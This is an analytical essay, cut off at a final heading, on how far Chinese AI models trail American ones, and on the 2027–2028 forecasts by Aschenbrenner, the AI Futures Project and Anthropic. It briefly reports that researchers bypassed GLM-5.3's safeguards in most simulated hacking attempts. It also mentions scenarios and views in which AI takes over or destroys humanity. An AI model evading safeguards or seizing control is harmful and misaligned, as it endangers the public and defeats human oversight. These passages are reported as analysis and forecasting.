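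According to McGuire, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which would be nearly 18-fold over two years. Epoch AI's projections imply that from 2026 to 2028, Nvidia's production would grow a little over fourfold and Huawei's, with Chinese HBM, about eightfold. Neither would keep pace with the past growth in computing power for training, so companies in both countries would have to train for longer, use a larger share of their chips for each run or accept slower growth. McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse because its production grows by a steady amount while demand multiplies. Epoch AI's figures show Chinese production multiplying too, but from a tiny base.

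Better methods help a country with less computing power catch up. If the computing power needed for a given result falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a country with a twenty-fifth of its rival's computing power could repeat the rival's result after log₄(25), or about 2.3 years, without adding any chips. With a hundredth, it would take 3.3 years. A gap in computing power four times as wide would therefore delay the follower by only one more year. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, so Chinese companies must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

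## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, put the lag at "several months or more". The measured lag tends to be longer on tests that developers have not seen than on public benchmarks. Any deadline based on the size of the American lead therefore depends on who measured the lead and how.

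### How to compute a lag

Researchers pick a level of capability, find the first model on each side that reached it, and subtract the dates:

lag = date the follower reached the score − date the leader first reached it

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September.

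The measured lag depends on which date is used for the follower's release. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag is 52 days if counted to the start of paid access and 64 if counted to the promised date for the weights. Raschka's 93 days is a slightly different measure, the age of the frontier that the best open model now matches, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

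A single release can also change the lag by months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb ran a similar calculation on another Artificial Analysis index and found that DeepSeek V3 lagged by 9.8 months in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind.

Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so it trailed Kimi by almost three months. According to SemiAnalysis, the first open model to approach the frontier was an American one, Meta's Llama-2-70B, in 2023. The gap between open and closed models measures the gap between the two countries only while the best open models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. It also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private.

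The published lag is also based only on publicly released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of public models leaves it out. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the published one.

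### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

The US government tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

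P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results together, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore roughly 13 times those of DeepSeek's model, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

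On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model matched American models that were only about two months old. The difference between the two estimates came mostly from the newer and less public tests. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so those tests barely distinguished them. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

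CAISI has a stake in the result. When NIST, the agency that houses it, published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also can't rerun PortBench. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. An independent comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and also found a gap, with open models 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones.

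In July, CAISI applied its method to GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model to GPT-5.2 overall and to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested both Chinese models' hacking abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the frontier. The table compares these results with yaroslavvb's.

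| Method | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | about 2 months | – |
| Artificial Analysis scores | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK government tests, hacking | 4–7 months | 4–7 months |
| US government tests, hacking | – | about 4 months |
| US government tests, all subjects | about 8 months | about 6 months |

A developer can get a high score on a public benchmark without cheating by training on similar problems, even if the model gets little better at anything else. This is harder to do for unfamiliar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag on its general index of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is about seven months on a test of whether models can follow photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task few companies are likely to have trained for.

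The smallest published gap comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compares the countries partly through Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. Fortune's account of the same report puts the lead in May 2023 at more than 300 points, which corresponds to about 85%.

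People comparing two chatbot answers now choose American and Chinese models almost equally often. But they rarely ask for tasks that would take an agent a day, and an even vote on short answers is compatible with a 34-percentage-point gap on PortBench.

None of these measures includes price, on which Chinese models do better. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that can afford twice as many attempts may get more work from the weaker model if it can cheaply check which attempts succeeded. Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is. A model that solves the same 60% of tasks every time gets the same score as one that solves any task 60% of the time, but an employer would find the first much easier to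 use.

### Hacking

Several groups have measured the lag in hacking separately. In May 2026 Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is only 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes tested K3 on exploit development, in which a model gets a known software flaw and must build a working attack from it. K3 scored 32.2%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 was therefore much further behind in the ability that worried Amodei than a general index had made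 it look.

China narrowed that gap in the autumn. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Anthropic has an interest in stressing how quickly such abilities spread. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer lag using Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both figures fall at or just below the bottom of Amodei's range.

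The newest comparison, from December, is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June at breaking into three simulated networks, which puts it four to five months behind. The institute had measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026, and it concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

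For network attackers, the lag in the capabilities they can use may be shorter than any of these figures. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but the same techniques failed against Claude models.

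### Converting months into capability

The significance of a lag of a few months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Between 1 September and 11 November 2026, Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's general index rose from 166 to 174, judging by Epoch's October and November newsletters (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). That eight-point gain equals the average gap between open and closed models that Epoch AI measured in May, which then corresponded to a lag of four months.

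METR's time horizons, the lengths of software task that models complete half the time, allow a rough conversion. If both countries' models follow the same exponential trend, the leader's horizon exceeds the follower's by:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months and its older estimate of seven months. Assuming the 3.6-month doubling time, the last column shows the time horizon of the follower's model on the day the leader's model first reaches 167 hours, or one working month.

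| Lag | Ratio, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio, doubling every 7 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 94 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 | 36 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 | 17 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 11 | 1.6 hours |

With a three-month lag, both countries have AI that can work alone for weeks, and the leader's advantage is one of degree. A lead of 12 to 24 months, as in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, would change the kind of work the lagging country could leave to AI. At 12 months, a manager there would have to split a month-long project into about ten pieces and check each one. At 24 months, the project would have to be split into about a hundred pieces, and people would do much of the work of planning and combining them.

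The conversion combines a lag measured on one set of tests with a growth rate measured on another. METR's tasks are software tasks with checkable answers, and CAISI's PortBench results suggest that eight months is a safer estimate of China's lag on unfamiliar software work than three. The ratio of 100 also assumes that the recent pace lasts for two years. At the average pace since early 2025, a doubling every 4.4 months, the ratio would be 44. A time horizon ten times as long doesn't make a country ten times as rich or as well armed, because much of the work a country needs consists of short tasks that both models can do.

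### Why a large gap in chips leaves a small lag

Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. One reason is that companies trained today's models on chips they already had, and Chinese companies had many foreign ones. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI's tracking of chip imports shows that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a sevenfold gap.

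The follower's position also improves every year. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and a country's supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds for new capacity worldwide, then the country can do ten times as much each year. The time it needs to make up a sevenfold gap is:

lag = log₁₀(7.2) ≈ 0.86 years, or about 10 months

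With the fivefold gap in installed chips that Adam Segal reported for 2025, the calculation gives a lag of a little over eight months, which matches CAISI's figure. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their best model and that China's supply grows as fast as the world's. Still, it suggests that the chip gap can explain a lag of eight months once foreign chips are counted, while the lag of two or three months on public benchmarks needs another explanation.

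The best-documented explanation for that remainder is that public benchmarks understate the lag. CAISI and the 17-benchmark comparison both found that the lag is several months longer on less familiar tests than on public ones, which is more direct evidence than any other proposed cause has.

Foreign chips, many of them smuggled, explain why the relevant gap is fivefold or sevenfold rather than 25-fold. Epoch's import figures exclude computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, because they count chips by where they arrive rather than where their users are. If China's usable share is 15% rather than 10%, the expected lag falls from ten months to about eight.

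Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the explanation that American companies stress most. A Chinese developer could send millions of questions to an American model and use the answers as training data, saving much of the work of finding good data. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes how accusations of distillation grew in the autumn of 2026, when American security agencies took up the issue and OpenAI published its first report on countering it. Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic and others had tightened their defences, and some observers took this as an admission of distillation.

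佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample because Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. This is suggestive at best, since Moonshot could have trained on answers it collected earlier, and the defences may have slowed copying without stopping it. Moonshot says K3's large improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. Those changes are real, but a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on another model's answers. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

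The gains in efficiency are easier to estimate. One of Moonshot's techniques, which lets later layers of a model draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones, matched a standard model's performance with 20% less training compute in the company's experiments. If the ability to repeat a result grows tenfold a year, that saves a little over a month. Shortening the lag from ten months to three would take about six independent gains of that size that American companies lacked. Moonshot lists four main innovations in K3, so efficiency could plausibly account for a good part of the difference, but American engineers are improving their methods too.

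Published research helps any follower skip the experiments that failed and copy the ones that worked. It probably does more to keep Chinese companies close to one another than to keep them close to American companies that publish neither research nor weights, since Chinese companies publish their weights and their rivals can inspect them. Amazon can read the same papers and buy chips that Moonshot can't, but its best open model is still three months further behind. A company's skill and priorities can evidently matter as much as its access to chips.

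### Forecasts of parity

Past lags do not show when Chinese models will catch up. The British institute's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 within about a year, a trend that would lead to parity around 2028 if it continued. Over much the same period, Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, and the British institute's figure has since stopped falling. If Chinese models stay eight months behind, they will not reach parity no matter how fast they improve.

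DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena in February 2025, but by March 2026 the United States led again. A forecast that China will "catch up" in a given year therefore needs to specify a test and how long the tie must last.

Bloomberg Intelligence reportedly projected in October 2026 that China would equal the United States in influence on the AI market by 2030. China could gain that influence while its models remained months behind in capability, so the projection is consistent with an American capability lead of any size discussed here. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those queries are routine, and a cheap model that was at the frontier last spring can answer them.

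Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on technical ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. He also expects closed companies to pull ahead where they can train models directly on feedback from their users. On his account, a Chinese company that gives its weights away gains influence but may lose the income it needs to keep up. Chinese models could then be used in more offices around the world while falling further behind the frontier.

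The current lag is short compared with the uncertainty in a government's forecast of the year the decisive capability will arrive. If American companies reached that capability in January 2028, an eight-month lag would put a Chinese equivalent in September, and a three-month lag would put it in April. The United States would have to turn its lead into a more durable advantage within those months, or lengthen the lead beforehand.

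## Scenarios that name 2027 or 2028

A lead of a few months matters most in the year when decisive AI arrives. Three widely read documents put that year at 2027 or 2028: Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) and Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026. All three combine a forecast with assumptions about what happens once it comes true. The forecasts are similar, but Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want the United States to extend its lead, while the AI Futures Project, which now has the earliest dates of the three, wants companies to pause.

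### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI before he published his 165-page essay in June 2024. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out his reasoning. He extended trends in computing power, spending, algorithms and energy, and concluded that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027. He expected such AI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would then accelerate every field of science and technology, giving their owner a decisive military advantage.

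Only the 2027 date comes from measured trends. The prediction of superintelligence a year later relies on the assumption that automated researchers would have enough chips for their experiments, and the predicted military advantage relies on the assumption that armed forces could use new science before a rival caught up.

His advice depends on all of this being true. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he writes that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that "the United States must win". He wants democracies to have a "healthy lead" to give them a margin for error in the dangerous period when superintelligence first appears. He also thinks only American leadership could produce an agreement to stop its spread. Part of the lead's value is therefore that it gives a country time to be careful, but using that time reduces the lead.

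Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His forecasts have done reasonably well so far. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a forum post from March, found that his clearest miss was revenue. An AI model did most of the checking for the post. He had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the best figure when the post was written was $60 billion. It is too early to judge his forecast for 2027.

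### AI 2027 and its American lead

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in detail a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. They based it on trends, war games and comments from experts, and wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They say they aimed for accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. In the race ending, AI destroys humanity, so the United States does not benefit from being ahead in 2027.

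The title makes the date seem firmer than the group intended. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year, with medians somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AI will more likely than not arrive after 2029.

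Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true as written. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Writing out a scenario is therefore a poor way to learn how likely the 2027 date is, but it is a good way to find steps that don't fit together, and it produces predictions that people can grade later.

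The scenario bases the American lead on estimates of who has the world's advanced AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of them, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. Yet it put China only three to six months behind, because the lead depends on how much computing power goes into one project. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the story, China starts merging its efforts in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's computing power into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15–20%.

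The American project therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese one. If a country's ability to repeat a result grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation from chips and better methods, the lag is:

12 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 2 months, and 12 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 4 months

That is close to the lower end of the group's range. Without the merger, a Chinese company would have 1% of the world's computing power and an American one would have 15%, and the same formula gives 14 months.

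China did not merge its projects. When Lifland and colleagues checked the scenario in August 2026, they judged that the part called "China Wakes Up" had not happened, but that the lag they had predicted was about right. It was four months on Epoch AI's index, although they suspected that the index understated it. Since the event that was supposed to produce this lag did not happen, something else must be keeping Chinese companies close, such as rented chips, distillation or published research. The AI Futures Project's chip shares cannot show how long that will last.

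Some readers objected that China could make up for having fewer chips by having more researchers. The group replied that the supply of chips for experiments would limit what those researchers could do. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the supply of researchers, all as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so it thought a Chinese advantage of two to four times would make little difference. That seems to understate the effect. If progress followed a simple power law through those numbers, four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. The true effect is probably smaller, because the thousandfold case also raises the average researcher's quality.

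The group's view of the contest depends heavily on when the rapid acceleration comes. It wrote that if this happened only in the 2030s, "China will be in a strong position", because China might by then be making large numbers of its own chips. Strict enforcement of export controls could delay that until the late 2030s.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published eight months after the scenario, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The dates moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Within a year the group had reversed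 most of this delay.

| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman AI; Kokotajlo's median was 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the previous model |
| February 2026 | At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029 |
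| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 |

The rows refer to different events, so they do not form a single series, but the change between August and November is still large. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

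In August, even the fastest version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that they inferred in November from METR's study of Anthropic. Their December and November revisions both depended on the speed-up from AI before full automation, which outsiders can hardly measure. An official who pushed back plans in January 2026 because of the 2034 headline would have lost most of the extra years by autumn.

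In November, their various methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. A near date is as good an argument for stopping development as for trying to win, and they recommended pausing or greatly slowing frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wants a pause and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

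### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic and its chief executive have named a year at least four times since January 2025, with somewhat different wording each time.

| Date | Statement | Time until the date named |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things is most likely in 2026–2027 | 1–3 years |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House: powerful AI could come as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | 1½–3 years |
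| January 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI could come in as little as one to two years | 1–2 years |
| May 2026 | Policy paper: transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 | 1½–2½ years |

These forecasts differ more in confidence than in the year they name. In its submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When it announced the submission on its website, it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which is a firmer claim and excludes most of 2027. Anthropic also gave a much looser date in the submission, writing that powerful AI would arrive "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

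Short summaries of a forecast can also omit its range. Fortune reported Amodei's January 2026 forecast as one to two years, while Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* said that powerful AI could be two years away. Neither account is wrong, but if a policy takes more than a year to take effect, it may already be too late to start it under the one-year forecast and not under the two-year one.

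### The two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. The first follows if American policymakers tighten the controls on China, and the second if they keep the controls as they are or loosen them.

| | If Washington acts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models are 12–24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
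| Chips | The gap widens, and enforcement frustrates smuggling and foreign rental | Licensed, smuggled and rented American chips keep Chinese companies going |
| Use at home | AI brings the United States unprecedented growth | China puts slightly weaker models to better use in its economy and armed forces |
| Sales abroad | Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, above all in poorer countries |
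| Hacking | American defenders close many of the gaps | Chinese hackers get into more infrastructure in the US and elsewhere |

Anthropic wants policymakers to close the remaining routes to computing power by acting against smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and by spending more on enforcement. It also wants them to restrict Chinese access to American models, including through a law making clear that large-scale distillation is illegal, and to keep promoting American AI abroad.

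The company sees a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. It says American companies have the best models, a large lead in chips and far more capital than Chinese companies, at a time when AI is starting to help build its successors. It gives no calculation to show why the year is 2026 rather than 2027. Given the usual delay before chip controls take effect, some measures aimed at 2028 could wait until 2027.

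Since then, the US government's November rule on rented chips has met part of the first request, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China earlier in the autumn went against it.

In the worse scenario, the American lead in 2028 is "a few months", close to the "at least several months" that Anthropic estimated in May 2026. The paper's introduction describes this future as one in which China catches up with America and even overtakes it, but in the scenario itself Chinese models stay behind. China gains by using AI better and selling it more cheaply. So the policies are meant mainly to create a lead in models several times as long as the current one, rather than to prevent its loss.

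How fast would the lead have to grow? Suppose the lag was eight months in the spring of 2026, as CAISI measured for DeepSeek's model. Over the next 24 months American companies make 24 months of progress. If the lag then stands at 12 months, Chinese companies have made 20 months of American progress in the same time:

Chinese pace = (24 − increase in the lag) ÷ 24

| Lag in spring 2026 | Pace that gives a 12-month lag in 2028 | Pace that gives a 24-month lag in 2028 |
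|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 83% of the American pace | 33% |
| 4 months | 67% | 17% |

A 12-month lead requires Chinese AI development to slow noticeably, and a 24-month lead requires it to almost stall even though China would keep the chips it already has.

Anthropic's own evidence on chips also supports the lower end. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which equals a lead of 12.5 months by the tenfold-a-year rule. A 24-month lead would require a hundredfold advantage, or something else that speeds up American research but not China's. Ending distillation would help, and so would AI that improves AI, if China could not use or steal it.

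### Can a window close in a contest without a finish line?

In one paper, Anthropic warns against calling the competition a race because the word "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest for advantage. Yet the paper ends by saying that decisions made in 2026 "will determine the future of transformative AI". If there is no finish line, a country that is behind in 2028 can presumably catch up by 2032, so it is not obvious why decisions made in 2026 should settle the outcome.

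The two claims can both be true if the window is closing on particular measures while the contest goes on. A chip rule adopted in 2028, for example, will not affect that year's models. The disadvantage of acting late may also grow with time. A company with better AI and more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which give it still better AI. A lead held when AI begins to do much of the research would then grow by itself, and a government that waited could still act but would face a larger gap.

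This makes the paper consistent but weakens its conclusion, since a window of this kind makes later action harder without making it useless. The argument also needs leads to compound, and Anthropic has become more confident that they do. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether a world with only American powerful AI would last, and spoke of "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable. The 2026 paper says without qualification that an advantage in computing power compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself".

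Leaks make it harder for a lead to compound. The AI Futures Project thinks the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another because they learn each other's methods by reading papers, studying models or hiring each other's staff. Stealing a finished model would close the gap at once. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic warned that losing even one frontier model could badly damage the whole system of export controls, and asked the government to help protect American laboratories. The three requests in the 2028 paper don't include this help, which is a strange omission because a lead that thieves can copy is not durable, however many chips the leader has.

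Even in the favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, so the United States gains one or two years, which Anthropic calls "breathing room" to set rules and norms. The extra time clearly helps against hacking, because defenders can find and fix flaws before an attacker has the same tool. Its value for setting norms is less clear, since China would have little reason to accept rules written in 2028 once it had equally good AI in 2030.

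### Ding's objections

The sharpest criticism came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he asked why the predicted arrival date had moved from 2026 to 2028. He wrote that he has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that time that general AI was two years away. He joked that he looked forward to next year's paper about a window closing in 2030.

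He is right that the distance has hardly changed. In January 2025 the middle of Amodei's range was about two years away, and in May 2026 the start of 2028 was still more than a year and a half away. But the 2025 range ran to the end of 2027, so the forecast had not failed when Ding wrote and still has not. A company that expects AI in 2027 can also say, without contradiction, that AI will have arrived by 2028. Todd also found company leaders only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, which counts against treating the date as a running joke.

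His point is stronger against the window than against the forecast. In January 2025, Amodei wanted the government to close loopholes "fast enough" to keep millions of chips from China by 2026–2027. Sixteen months later, Anthropic reported that the loopholes were still open but still described 2026 as the great opportunity. The earlier urgency was therefore overstated, either because the first delay did less harm than Amodei's argument had implied or because the later arrival of powerful AI had given Washington extra time.

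Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, an American-led democratic one and an authoritarian one. He thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression will become entrenched around the world if Chinese models keep pace, and he compares this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also does not accept that there will be an all-American and an all-Chinese version of the technology. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot.

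CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag supports his point, because it falls between Anthropic's two scenarios. Other missing cases are easy to imagine. The United States could lead by 18 months in models and still lose in adoption, which Anthropic treats as a separate front. Transformative AI could also arrive in 2035, by which time China might have its own chips.

Anthropic's two scenarios illustrate what the company hopes for and fears, which is useful for seeing the stakes, but they do not test the policies it recommends. Export controls, distillation, American adoption and foreign sales all go well in one scenario and badly in the other, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the controls. To show that, Anthropic would have to change only the controls, and then repeat the exercise with a later arrival date.

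### Self-improving AI and the near years

A reader replied that Ding, apart from a single sentence, had dismissed the possibility of self-improving AI. If AI starts improving itself soon, the next few years could be decisive, even though people have said "two years" many times before.

Ding conceded that self-improvement might make AI different from the earlier technologies whose slow spread he has studied, but he doubted that organisations could keep up. He cited an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. He argued that a whole economy or army would need far longer to adjust.

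The evidence since May has strengthened the reader's side of the argument, at least inside AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic would mean for the researchers themselves. Part of all progress comes from larger training runs, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding methods takes both labour and chips. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up:

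2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much labour

Cotra raised this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. Cotra writes that if the process reinforces itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to its starting point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Cotra's steps then give only about three times as much labour, before her adjustment for harder ideas. That is still a large change in a year, but extrapolating from it gives less alarming results.

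In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but disputes what follows from them. He argues that they concern the automation of AI research and do not show whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else. People who expect a long delay usually expect it at that later stage, because data from other fields is hard to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

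Anthropic's 2025 submission defines powerful AI as having Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, command of every interface a person uses for digital work, the ability to work alone for hours, days or weeks, and control of physical equipment such as laboratory instruments. By December 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and METR's best time horizon was 27 hours on software tasks with checkable answers. So AI meets the definition in some fields and for tasks of about a day. But in Epoch AI's trial, none of the six models did the organisation's real work to the standard it expects of employees. Late 2026, the early end of the company's forecast, has almost passed without AI that meets the whole definition, but 2027 looks more plausible than it did when Ding wrote.

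Ding's doubt about adoption still holds, and it is a stronger objection to the 2028 paper than his jokes about the date. If AI takes ten years to change an economy or an army, a lead of 12 to 24 months will be over long before most of the benefits arrive, and both countries will spend most of the decade using equally good models. The lead would then be decisive only for things a country can do within that time, such as breaking into networks and perhaps speeding up AI research. Anthropic writes that a government can field new military abilities "in weeks, not years", but according to Ding it supports this with a discussion of wartime development in Ukraine, which is weak evidence for armed forces in general.

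### Anthropic's commercial interest

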